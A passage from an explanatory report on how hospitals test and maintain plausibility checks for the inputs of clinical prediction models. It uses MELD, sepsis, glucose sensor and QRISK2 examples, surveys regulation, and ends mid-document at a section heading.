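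The team has so far tested only the first model. It answered correctly in 83 of 125 attempts (66%), compared with 15 of 125 for a model that had the data in its prompt but no database tools. The first model got every simple count right but only 30% of comparisons between groups. Nobody yet knows how many of its 42 wrong drafts the checks would catch, or how many correct ones they would block.

Wu and colleagues tested fixed rules for checking the output of five language models. Their recommended version does not use a second model. If the software could not repair an answer that broke a rule, it withheld the answer and referred the case to a clinician. At most 6% of the answers users received then broke a rule, but this figure is partly circular because the software withholds answers for breaking the same kinds of rule. The clinicians' workload also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet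 4.5 delivered over 99% of its answers directly, while Qwen 7B, a small model, delivered fewer than half. Without a clinician to refer cases to, up to 50% of Qwen's answers broke a rule.

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 cases from a larger model, Llama 70B. Of the 30 answers that had passed every rule, the physician rated five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. All five involved faulty medical reasoning, such as misreading a laboratory result. The physician rated none of the 20 withheld cases harmful, but in those cases the rating applied to the replacement message, which only advised consulting a clinician. The review therefore does not show whether the software was right to withhold the original answers.

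A second model is most useful for mistakes like these, which are hard to catch with fixed rules. In the letter about potassium, it could check only whether 6.8 is the latest valid result. If the second model rejects the value, the software should hold it for a person to review. Even if the model accepts the value, the software should keep any flags from fixed rules, because the second model may have misread the letter in the same way as the first.

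## Testing the checks and keeping them valid

A hospital can find out what a check misses by giving it inputs that are known to be wrong. This works for a fixed rule, a learned model or a language model. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Test each rule with made-up cases.
2. Plant errors of different kinds and sizes in copies of real records, and count how many the check finds.
3. Run the AI model on the errors that the check missed, and measure how far its output moves.
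4. Run the check silently on live data while people work as before.
5. Switch the check on, and keep reviewing a random sample of what it passes.

Testing with made-up cases reveals programming mistakes. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* call for testing values below, at and above every limit, along with absurd values, missing results and cases that break several rules at once. If the upper limit for potassium is 15 mmol/L, a result of exactly 15 shows whether the programmer wrote "less than" or "at most". A Turkish laboratory, described in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, used 720 simulated results to cover every rule, then ran the rules on about two million past results.

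Passing these tests means only that the software follows its rules. In the thyroid study mentioned earlier, the software handled 503 simulated cases as its designers intended, but some of its limits later proved too tight.

### Planting errors of different sizes

Planted errors should copy the faults the pipeline really produces, such as swapped patients, dilution, wrong units and old values. Each kind needs several sizes, because a check that catches every large error may miss all the small ones. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish hospital's rule for EDTA contamination. The rule holds a result if potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium, magnesium or alkaline phosphatase is low. Contamination that raises potassium from 4.1 to 4.9, or even to 6.9, therefore passes. A laboratory that planted only heavy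 contamination would measure excellent sensitivity without discovering that the rule misses milder cases.

To test the checks, engineers should plant errors in records from a period that nobody used to set the limits. They keep a list of every change and an untouched copy of the records, which they also run through the checks to measure the false-alarm rate. They should plant each error where it would occur in practice. A value entered in the wrong unit directly in the model's input table skips the conversion software, which might have corrected the value or replaced it with a normal one.

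### How far a missed error moves the output

A missed error does little harm if the model barely responds to it. The original Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant, is simple enough to show this by hand. *Cholesterol esterification in plasma as a biomarker for liver function* gives a formula equivalent to this one:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

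Here ln is the natural logarithm, creatinine and bilirubin are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and INR is a standardised measure of clotting time. The formula treats any value below 1 as 1, and any creatinine above 4 as 4. The final score is a whole number.

If creatinine reads 10% high, the score rises by 9.57 × ln(1.10), or about 0.9 points. A patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 5.0 and an INR of 1.5 scores 23.7, which rounds to 24. With creatinine misread as 2.2, the score is 24.6, which rounds to 25.

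Çinpolat's laboratory holds back any creatinine result that differs from the patient's previous one by more than 17.9%. The next table applies that limit to a patient whose true creatinine has stayed at 1.5 mg/dL.

| Planted error | Does the change limit flag it? | Points added to MELD |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too high | No | 0.5 |
| 10% too high | No | 0.9 |
| 17% too high | No | 1.5 |
| 25% too high | Yes | 2.1 |
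| Doubled | Yes | 6.6 |
| Micromoles per litre read as mg/dL | Yes | 9.4 |

The unit error turns 1.5 into about 133, which the formula then caps at 4. The cap limits the damage but also makes an absurd input look like severe kidney failure, so the check has to run before the cap.

In real records, the patient's creatinine also changes between tests. If it has truly fallen by 10% and the new result is 25% too high, the recorded rise is only 12.5%, and the result passes the check. The check's sensitivity therefore increases gradually with the size of the error, and a hospital has to measure it on real pairs of results.

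The formula also shows that INR most needs checking. A 10% error in INR adds 1.1 points to the score, while the same error in bilirubin adds only 0.4. Lisman, Van Leeuwen and colleagues sent samples from 15 patients to seven European laboratories for *Interlaboratory variability in assessment of the model of end-stage liver disease score* (2008). The highest and lowest scores for the same patient differed by 4.8 points on average. Differences in INR alone accounted for 2 to 12 points, creatinine for up to 3, and bilirubin for only 1. The Bangkok laboratory's 40% change limit on clotting time would be far too loose for this score, because a 40% error in INR adds 3.8 points.

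A difference of one or two points in the score can matter. *Comparing Jaffe and Enzymatic Methods for Creatinine Measurement at Various Icterus Levels* explains that the risk of dying before a transplant rises exponentially with the score, so small changes near the top of the scale are clinically very significant.

Kaya, Quast and colleagues (2026) studied a real bias of this size in *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation*. Bilirubin can interfere with the Jaffe method, which more than 60% of the laboratories in German and American quality programmes use to measure creatinine. In 32 patient samples, Jaffe results were about 7% too high, plus a small constant error. Correcting for this changed 12.1% of 251,637 American MELD scores calculated with the original formula, mostly downwards and by no more than two points. The United States now uses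 a revised score, but Europe still allocates livers by the original.

Although a 7% bias adds about 0.7 points, it did not change most scores, because 41% of the creatinine values were below 1, where the formula ignores differences, and the correction was small for many other patients. A delta check would not reveal the bias, which affects the old and new results alike.

Random variation does less damage. *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables* (2024) added random variation to the inputs of 6,093 MELD scores, at the level laboratories normally consider desirable. Only 0.92% of the scores moved by a point or more, but 5.5% of patients changed risk category, presumably because their scores were already close to a boundary.

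### Bias in a sepsis model

A learned model has no short formula to work through, so engineers have to change its inputs and run it again. Yesil, Talli and colleagues did this in the sepsis experiment mentioned earlier (*Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*), using data from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness. They applied the 26 combinations of bias to measurements of white cells, platelets and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation. All the biases were within accepted limits for laboratory tests, and the largest were 7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate.

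The model's AUC was 90.6% on the original data and 87.8% under the worst combination. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the original AUC ran from 80.6% to 98.7%, so a study of this size could easily miss a real loss of three points.

AUC is also a weak measure for this purpose because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a faulty analyser raised every patient's risk score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more patients would cross the alert threshold. A hospital should therefore count how many decisions change.

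Counting the missed errors that change a decision can reverse the choice between two checks. Suppose engineers plant 1,000 errors in the inputs to the deterioration model. One check finds 700, but 60 of the 300 it misses move a patient across the alert threshold. Another finds only 600, but just 10 of the 400 it misses move a patient across the threshold. The second check is less sensitive but allows fewer wrong decisions.

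### Changing an input in a known direction

Engineers can also test a model without knowing the right answer for any patient. In a metamorphic test, they change one input and check whether the output moves in the medically expected direction. For example, raising potassium from 4.2 to 6.8 should not lower the predicted risk of deterioration.

Wu, E and Chen (2026) propose 12 such tests for intensive-care models in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* but have not yet run them. They did run five similar tests on three heart-disease models, using data from 61 patients. The models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, but their predictions often moved in the wrong direction. Increasing ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, lowered the predicted risk in 77 to 87% of cases.

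The fault may lie in the data. The paper reports that 54.5% of patients have heart disease, but in the original version of this dataset about 46% do, and 54% are healthy. If the labels were swapped, the models would have learned to predict which patients are healthy, and their AUCs would look just as good. The tests would then have found a serious error that AUC could not reveal.

The team also planted an error by reversing the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, then retrained the models. AUC changed by at most 0.007. Before each metamorphic test, a simple range filter removed any patient whose blood pressure was outside 80 to 220. The filter caught the error in all 61 patients and removed them, so the test never ran. The paper's reported shift of 31 to 67 percentage points in the share of failed tests is therefore misleading.

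Metamorphic tests examine the model, so they complement planted-error tests, which examine the check. Clinicians also need to check the rules behind metamorphic tests carefully, since a rule such as "higher blood pressure never lowers risk" may be false for some patients. The proposal includes a review by intensive-care doctors, which has not yet taken place.

### Running silently beside people

During a silent run, the check records its flags on live data, but nobody acts on them. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend this step between tests on old data and live use, because it reveals false alarms and extra work without affecting patients. It is less useful for measuring how many errors the check misses. A laboratory with two mislabelled tubes a day would have only about 60 in a month, and its staff would miss some of those too.

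Çinpolat's laboratory ran its rules this way for about six months, on roughly 1.3 million results. A column beside each result showed whether the software would have released it and, if not, which rule had stopped it. Staff could spot a faulty rule immediately, but seeing the software's decision may have influenced their own. Çinpolat did not compare human and software decisions for every sample, so the study has no rates for wrong releases or needless holds.

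*Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, by Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, reports both wrong releases and needless holds. The rules it tested would have released 198,879 of 246,579 results and held the rest. Specialists disagreed with 45 of the releases (0.02%) and 2,057 of the holds (about 4%). The paper calls wrong releases "false positives" and needless holds "false negatives", while the thyroid study uses the two terms the other way round. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask for the numbers of "wrong releases" and "needless holds".

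### What 151 correct results can prove

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a five-day trial at a Beijing hospital in which technologists checked a random 151 of 4,540 released results and found no errors. The true error rate could still have been 2%, since a sample of that size would then contain no errors about 5% of the time.

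If a share *p* of all released results is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% and *n* at 151, this chance is about 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If all *n* sampled results are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

In its first three months of live use, the system released 43,224 specimens. The table shows how many wrong releases there could still be after reviewing different samples.

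| Results reviewed, all correct | Highest likely error rate | Possible wrong releases among 43,224 |
|---|---|---|
| 151 | 2% | 860 |
| 300 | 1% | 430 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 43 |
| 4,540 | 0.07% | 29 |

According to the study's methods section, senior technologists would review every result in the trial, which would have given the last row of the table. The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. They would probably miss a mislabelled tube with ordinary values, so the real uncertainty is larger.

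The technologists also reviewed about one in ten of the 1,373 specimens that the software held during the trial, and found no needless holds. In live use, reviewers checked 381 held specimens and found 36 (9.4%) that the software had held only because a value was outside its range limits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the trial's sample of about 137 specimens would have been far below 1 in 10,000. The reviewers probably used different standards in the two phases, so a hospital should write down what counts as a needless hold before the first review.

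The laboratory then loosened the limits that had proved too tight, and the share of results released rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. The study also reports a shorter waiting time, but no new review. Looser limits can let more errors through, so this was a good time to review another sample of released results.

A hospital can review a large random sample of results in the first weeks after going live and a smaller one later. It can also review more results from just inside the limits, where errors may be more common, and more results for inputs to which the model is especially sensitive. It should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample alone, because the additional results are not representative.

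### When limits go out of date

Çinpolat describes a laboratory whose limits were too wide from the start. It had set its release range for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, by widening the normal range by the total error allowed for each test. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply then altered some results slightly. These results stayed inside both the widened range and the change limits, so the software kept approving them until staff noticed during the trial period.

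The laboratory went back to checking results against the normal range, which catches a shifted result only if it falls outside that range. Detecting smaller shifts requires averaging results over many patients, and Çinpolat lists the lack of such averages as a shortcoming of the system.

A change in measuring method can make a good limit wrong. Kaya and colleagues found that Jaffe creatinine results were higher than those from the newer enzymatic method by 6.2% plus 0.15 mg/dL. A patient with a Jaffe result of 2.27 mg/dL would therefore have a result of 2.0 after a switch to the enzymatic method. This 12% fall passes the 17.9% change limit but lowers the MELD score by 1.2 points.

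A change of unit can be hard to notice, and a delta check may stop flagging it before anyone has fixed the problem. Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, give the example of D-dimer, a blood test used to look for clots. Laboratories report it in two kinds of unit that differ about twofold, and both give believable numbers. If a laboratory switched units without telling the hospital, a delta check would flag a large share of patients at first. The flags would stop once each patient had a previous result in the new unit, but every value the model received would still be about twice or half what it should be.

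Carobene and colleagues recommend recording the unit, method, analyser and, where possible, reagent batch for every laboratory value that a model uses. A check can then compare these labels with the ones in the model's training data and flag any change on the day it happens.

A change in the mix of patients can also change how often a check raises flags. In a week-long test at the Beijing laboratory, ten rules about unlikely combinations of thyroid results flagged 75 of 5,668 specimens. Fourteen of those, nearly a fifth, came from infants and children, although only about 3% of the specimens in the study came from people who were not adults. If the hospital opened a children's ward, these rules would probably raise many more flags.

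The Croatian recommendations call for rechecking the system after any change in the rules or the analysis, and at least once a year at first. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, about a system introduced by a Chinese laboratory in 2012, advises constant optimisation and validation. A saved set of planted errors makes this easy, because engineers can rerun it after each change and compare the results with the previous run. They should add to the set every real error that the check misses.

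The saved set also avoids a problem with learned checks. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a clinical AI system, studied by Day and colleagues, whose outputs influenced the people classifying new cases. Those classifications then became training data for the next version and affected how accurate it appeared. A hospital needs some test cases that people have judged without the software's help.

### What laws and standards require

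Medical laboratories accredited under the international quality standard ISO 15189:2022 have to validate their autoverification and assess its risks to patients, according to Miler and colleagues. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad consider the standard's requirements for validation, documentation and traceability directly relevant to AI in a laboratory, although the standard is not specific to AI.

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute gives more detailed advice in its autoverification guidelines, AUTO10-A and AUTO15. Çinpolat explains that under these guidelines, each laboratory should fit the rules to its own patients and release results automatically only when quality control is acceptable.

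The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device, depending on what the software does. For AI devices, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe FDA guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out future changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. A manufacturer could use a plan to cover routine updates to a device's plausibility limits.

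The EU AI Act puts duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions back-up and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 26 requires deployers, such as a hospital that uses a company's model, to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Neither article mentions plausibility checks or sets a share of errors that a system must catch. A hospital that sends its own laboratory results to a model it has bought controls much of the input, so it cannot leave all the checking to the supplier.

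These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, which is how medical software usually counts as high-risk. Laboratory software that qualifies as a diagnostic device must also comply with the EU's separate regulation on such devices, which already applies.

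## Wrong inputs that pass every check

Even a well-tested check misses many small errors, because correct values vary too. For a patient whose potassium is usually about 4.0 mmol/L, the difference between consecutive correct results has a standard deviation of about 0.28 mmol/L, based on the variation figures used earlier for the reference change value. If the laboratory wants to flag suspicious rises and accepts false alarms on 5% of correct results, and the changes follow a normal distribution, it has to set the limit 1.64 standard deviations above zero, a rise of 0.46 mmol/L.

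Now suppose a fault adds 0.28 to today's result. The average change moves up by one standard deviation, so the limit is only 0.64 standard deviations above the new average. In a normal distribution 26% of values lie beyond that point, so the check finds 26% of such errors and passes the other 74%. The general formula is:

sensitivity = Φ(size of error − limit)

Both quantities are in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The table gives the sensitivity for three false-alarm rates.

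| Size of error | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 standard deviations | 91% | 75% | 46% |

The laboratory with 2,000 samples a day could handle flags on 2% of them, so its results would fall between the first two columns. Moving the limit only trades missed errors for false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) implies that, for values distributed like this, no other rule applied to the same number finds more upward errors at the same false-alarm rate.

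A second sample drawn a few minutes later makes the error easier to detect, because the patient's day-to-day variation has little effect on the comparison. Two correct results should then differ with a standard deviation of only about 0.11 mmol/L. The same error of 0.28 mmol/L is now 2.5 standard deviations, and a check with a 5% false alarm rate finds 79% of such errors.

### Sensors that read low

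Some devices are meant to make a second measurement unnecessary. People with diabetes use Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3, a wearable sensor that measures glucose continuously, instead of blood tests to decide on treatment. On 24 November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some sensors read lower than the true glucose level. By 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Such reports don't prove that the sensor caused each injury. The warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and all seven deaths occurred in other countries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*.

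Suppose a person's glucose is 14 mmol/L and the sensor shows 8. Both values are common in diabetes, so a range rule passes the reading. A dose calculator that recommends one unit of insulin for every 2 mmol/L above a target of 6 would suggest 1 unit instead of 4. The FDA warns that falsely low readings can lead people to take too little insulin or eat too much carbohydrate.

Users are supposed to interpret these sensors by looking at trends and several readings in a row, but that may not reveal the fault. A sensor that reads 6 mmol/L low from the first day still shows glucose rising after meals and falling after insulin, so a rule on the rate of change would pass it too. The FDA advises a blood test when the readings don't match the person's symptoms or expectations, but someone with high glucose may not feel ill for some time.

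According to Abbott, internal testing revealed the problem. Users could then enter their sensor's serial number on a website to find out whether to throw it away. This check relies on the reading's source instead of its size, so it works even when the value looks ordinary. Software that stores the serial number with each reading could run the same check automatically, but only after somebody has discovered the fault. Treating low readings more suspiciously would not be a general solution. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that Abbott recalled other sensors of the same model in September 2024 because they could read too high.

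### Codes lost in translation

A fault in the software that prepares a model's inputs can affect far more patients than one bad sensor. QRISK2 is an algorithm that British doctors used to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. TPP built it into SystmOne, the record software in Alexander Reid's case, where the calculator could fill in its inputs from the patient's record. But QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of diagnosis codes. TPP blamed the resulting errors on mistakes in translating between the two sets and on codes that were missing from the tool before TPP built it in, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

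Suppose a patient has an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke, and the record contains the code for it. If the translation table lacks that code, the calculator receives "no" for that condition. That answer is present, correctly formatted, and true for most people, so a check on the value would not flag it.

Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that TPP had identified the errors in April 2016 and that scores going back to 2009 might be wrong. The errors did not affect a score if a doctor had cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

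The regulator, MHRA (2016), described the overall risk to these patients as low. Geddes reports that the average difference between old and new scores was fairly small, and that the main danger was to patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold. At the time, official guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes did not work. A score one percentage point too low would not change the advice for a patient with a true risk of 30%, but a patient with a true risk of 10.5% and a score of 9.5% might not be told about statins.

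Monitoring the average score would probably have missed the fault, since some scores were too high and others too low. Counting diagnoses before and after the translation would have been more useful. If 300 patients in a practice have a code for some condition and the calculator receives "yes" for only 240 of them, codes are going missing. Engineers could also have compared a sample of SystmOne scores with the online version of QRISK2, which did not have these errors. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the MHRA had the tool disabled and planned to investigate whether it should have remained active for so long.

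### Correct values that mislead

Sometimes the record contains no wrong value. Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards* that nurses who measure a patient's breathing rate every four to six hours can miss a deterioration in between. A completeness rule that accepts any reading from the past six hours would pass this patient's record. A one-hour limit would catch the gap but also flag most of the stable patients on the ward.

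A record can also contain information that the model doesn't receive. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) mentions staff who write about an allergy in a separate note instead of choosing one of the software's options. A doctor may read the note, but a model that uses only the allergy field won't receive that information.

Changes in working habits can alter what a data field means. In the Dutch hospital department that Boonstra and colleagues studied, the software let doctors order tests only after they had clicked "start patient visit". Some doctors clicked it before the patient arrived so they could order blood tests in advance. If the patient did not turn up, the hospital's records still showed a started visit, and the patient could receive a bill. A model trained to predict missed appointments might count such a patient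 as present. The entry has a valid time and comes from the right doctor, so only someone who knows how the clinic works would suspect it.

Treatment can have a similar effect. Statins lower cholesterol, so an accurate cholesterol result from someone taking them gives a lower QRISK2 score than they would have without treatment. Geddes notes that if such a patient's new score is below 10%, nobody can tell whether the risk would still be high without the drug.

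Correct inputs can also go to a model that is wrong for the patient. QRISK2 should not be used for people over 85, or for those who already have cardiovascular disease, type 1 diabetes, moderate to severe kidney disease or an inherited form of high cholesterol. Doctors should treat them as high-risk without calculating a score. A simple rule can exclude them, but it relies on the diagnoses in the record. If the translation table loses a patient's diabetes code, the rule also fails to exclude that patient.

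### Twenty breaths a minute

On three respiratory wards in Nottingham, nurses recorded a breathing rate of exactly 20 in 22.7% of readings and 21 in only 3.4%. Gonem and colleagues compared 1,121 of the nurses' readings, from 31 patients, with readings from a sensor patch the patients wore at the same time. The patch readings followed a smooth curve that peaked at 24. The sudden drop between 20 and 21 in the nurses' readings has no physiological explanation, but at 21 the early warning score used in British hospitals rises by two points, which can oblige the nurse to call for medical help.

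Gonem and colleagues suspect that nurses estimated many of the rates instead of counting. They also suggest that some nurses may have counted breaths for 15 seconds and multiplied by four, which can give 20 or 24 but never 21, and 24 was also unusually common. The figures therefore don't prove that anyone was avoiding the extra points. Whatever the reason, 20 is a normal rate and passes every check. Counting how often each value occurs makes the problem obvious but doesn't show which of the 20s are wrong.

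The sensor's figures cannot yet safely replace the nurses'. About 95% of the sensor's readings were between 7.9 breaths below and 12.9 above the nurse's, and the two methods agreed on the direction of change only 56% of the time. Gonem and colleagues conclude that the device needs further development. They also cite conflicting evidence on which kind of reading is more useful. Kellett and colleagues found that automated rates predicted deaths in hospital and manual ones did not, while Churpek and colleagues found that manual rates better predicted admission to intensive care. One suggestion is that nurses had adjusted the number to reflect how worried they were. An inaccurate input can therefore contain real information, some of which a stricter check could remove.

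Staff also work around forms that don't suit their tasks. Boonstra and colleagues identified 11 workarounds that were still in use two years after a hospital introduced its record software. Five involved data entry, including leaving fields empty and recording incorrect data. The study covered one department, with 17 interviews and observations of six people, so it shows that such habits persist but not how common they are.

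Making a field mandatory eliminates blanks but doesn't guarantee that the entries are correct. *Effectiveness of Implementation of Electronic Malaria Information System* compares paper and electronic records in Thailand, where the electronic system has required fields and logic checks. On paper, health workers often left the "area classification", a measure of how much malaria an area has, blank because it was irrelevant to their work. In the electronic records it was 100% complete, probably because someone filled it in during data entry. That person may have looked up the right answer, but the two versions often disagreed on this field, as they did on dates and the place of infection. The definition of the classification also changes over time, and a completeness score reflects none of these problems.

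*Electronic immunization data collection systems* describes a more favourable example. Nurses using one vaccination system could not submit a record with an incomplete mandatory field, and managers described the data as high quality. The article reports that errors became rare after this change. However, the error reports flag missing and illogical entries, so they would miss a plausible invented entry.

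People may also enter a wrong value that happens to prevent a warning. *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* (Ridley) describes a study of emergency doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital who had to enter laboratory results when ordering a scan for blood clots in the lungs. They entered the results accurately more than 90% of the time. In 55 of 1,296 orders (4.2%), a wrong entry kept an alert from appearing. The researchers did not assess motives, so some or all of these entries may have been honest mistakes. The hospital could avoid this uncertainty by taking the results directly from the laboratory.

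### When someone alters an input on purpose

Someone who knows a check's limits can alter a value and stay inside them. A hospital therefore has to think about who might want to do this and what they could reach. The US standards institute NIST offers a scheme for this in a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies attacks partly by three properties of the attacker:

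| Property | Main possibilities | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model give wrong outputs, put it out of service, or extract private information | Who would gain from a wrong score? |
| Capability | Change live inputs, training data, the model or its code, or only send it queries | Which people and systems can write to the fields the model uses? |
| Knowledge | Full, partial or almost none | Who can see the rules and their limits? |

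Keeping the limits secret is a weak defence, because staff need to know why a value was flagged and many will learn the limits through daily use. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers test systems against attackers with full knowledge of the system to measure the worst case. A hospital can likewise assume that an attacker knows the limits when it judges its own checks.

A learned check doesn't solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another in which they defeated 13 proposed defences. They also cite work showing that detecting such inputs is as hard as building a model that withstands them. Much of this research used images, but they also list attacks on models that use tables of health or financial data. Some defences have held up better, such as training a model on manipulated examples,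 but that usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary data.

Real attackers may be less sophisticated. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that somebody had altered in fairly simple ways to evade it. This suggests that sending doubtful cases to a person catches some manipulation, but the count leaves out any altered pages that the system confidently accepted.

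Medical devices have security weaknesses too. Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall* (2026), a copy of an FDA record, lists another Abbott product as recalled on 2 December 2026, partly because of a security vulnerability. The record includes no reports of anyone exploiting it.

### Four defences and their limits

The first defence is to authenticate the source, using cryptography to confirm that a reading came from a known device and that nobody changed it on the way. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance for manufacturers, describes this as especially important where a forged reading could hurt a patient, such as on the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. The guidance also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, a common way to detect transmission errors. These protect against electrical noise but not against deliberate changes.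 Plausibility checks have a similar weakness, because most of their limits were set to catch accidental errors.

Authentication confirms that data are unaltered, but FDA stresses that the data may still be invalid. Readings from Abbott's faulty sensors could have passed a perfect authentication test, because each low reading did come from the sensor and could have arrived unchanged. A breathing rate that a nurse estimates and enters under her own name could pass too. FDA therefore also advises manufacturers to check, where appropriate, that incoming values are within safe limits.

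A second measurement can catch a false reading from a genuine source if the two measurements don't share the same faults. Suppose each is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in a million times. If one fault in ten affects both, this rises to about once in 10,000. The A330's two neighbouring sensors could fail together in this way. A blood test with a separate meter is a better check on the glucose sensor than another sensor from the same faulty batch. For QRISK2, running the SystmOne calculator again would have repeated the error. Typing the patient's history into the online version would have avoided the faulty translation, although typing could introduce new mistakes.

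Checking a sensor against a second measurement requires another blood test or more staff time. The FDA advises Abbott's users to do a second test only when something seems wrong, which reduces the extra work but relies on the user noticing a problem. A comparison at a fixed time, such as soon after fitting each new sensor, would not depend on symptoms, but it could miss a sensor that went wrong later.

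The third defence is a log of every change, including changes to limits and translation tables. A log rarely stops a wrong input, but it can help people find the affected patients. In the QRISK2 case, practices still had the original scores, so TPP's software could compare them with newly calculated ones and sort patients into groups for review. The first patients to be reviewed included those who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. For patients who had moved to a practice with different software, a national health data agency was to send the old and new scores to their current doctors.

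FDA recommends storing security logs away from the device, which makes it harder for someone who controls the device to erase them. However, another workaround that Boonstra and colleagues found was sharing login details, which makes the log record the wrong person. A log also can't show that a value was false when someone first entered it.

The last defence is to compare inputs with what people learn later. The hospital in Ridley's article could check typed results against the laboratory's own, a recorded weight against the next one, or a diagnosis used by a model against the one on the discharge letter. This can find believable errors that no rule could catch at the time. It comes too late for the first patients, and for some models it is very slow. QRISK2 predicts events over ten years, and the faulty version had been in use for about seven when TPP identified the errors. Treatment can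 also obscure the comparison. If a patient with a wrongly high score takes statins and has no heart attack, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the score was wrong or the drug worked.

### Limiting the damage

Plausibility checks still reduce the harm a wrong value can do, even when they can't detect it. For example, a 70 kg patient prescribed a drug at 1 mg per kilogram should receive 70 mg. If the only rule is to accept any weight from 30 to 250 kg, a wrong weight can raise the dose to 250 mg. A second rule that holds any weight more than 10% away from the last confirmed one reduces the maximum to 77 mg. For many drugs, an extra 7 mg would matter far less than an extra 180 mg. The limit is the same whether the wrong weight comes from a typing mistake, a broken scale or deliberate tampering.

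The check has to compare each reading with a value that someone has confirmed, not just with the last one the software accepted. A failing sensor that drifts upwards by 5% a day would pass a rule that rejects daily changes above 10%, yet after a week its readings would be about 40% too high. Comparing each reading with the last independent measurement would catch the drift on the second or third day.

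This protection is strongest when the harm grows with the size of the error, as it usually does with a drug dose, and much weaker when a small change can reverse a decision. One extra breath a minute can add two points to the early warning score, and one percentage point of risk can decide whether a doctor offers statins. Tightening the limits enough to catch such small errors would also flag a large share of correct values, as the table of detection rates shows.

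For these decisions, the software can run the model twice, as with the doubtful potassium result, but using the lowest and highest values that would have passed the check. Suppose a patient's heart risk is 25%, and no blood pressure within the limits would bring it below 10%. A small error in blood pressure then would not change the advice. If another patient's risk is 9.5% but could be anywhere from 8.8% to 10.4%, the nurse should measure the blood pressure again. This way, nurses repeat measurements only for patients whose treatment depends on them. However, the method tests only the inputs that engineers choose to vary, and it would not reveal a missing diagnosis.

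## Finding out whether harm falls

A check can catch wrong inputs without making any patient safer. It prevents harm only if staff act on the flag and the correction changes a decision that would have hurt someone. The table lists study outcomes, from the easiest to measure to the most important.

| What a study counts | Example | Why harm may not have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | Learned models that found swapped blood counts | Staff may ignore the flags |
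| Errors corrected | Farrell's retests, which confirmed 12 mislabelled tubes | The wrong values might have changed no decision |
| Near misses | The 33% fall at Amazon Pharmacy after MEDIC arrived | Pharmacists may have caught fewer errors, not made fewer |
| Harm to patients | Deaths from sepsis after COMPOSER went live | Something else may have changed at the same time |

Most studies of plausibility checks stop at the first row, often with errors that the researchers planted themselves.

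### Pumps that refuse a dose

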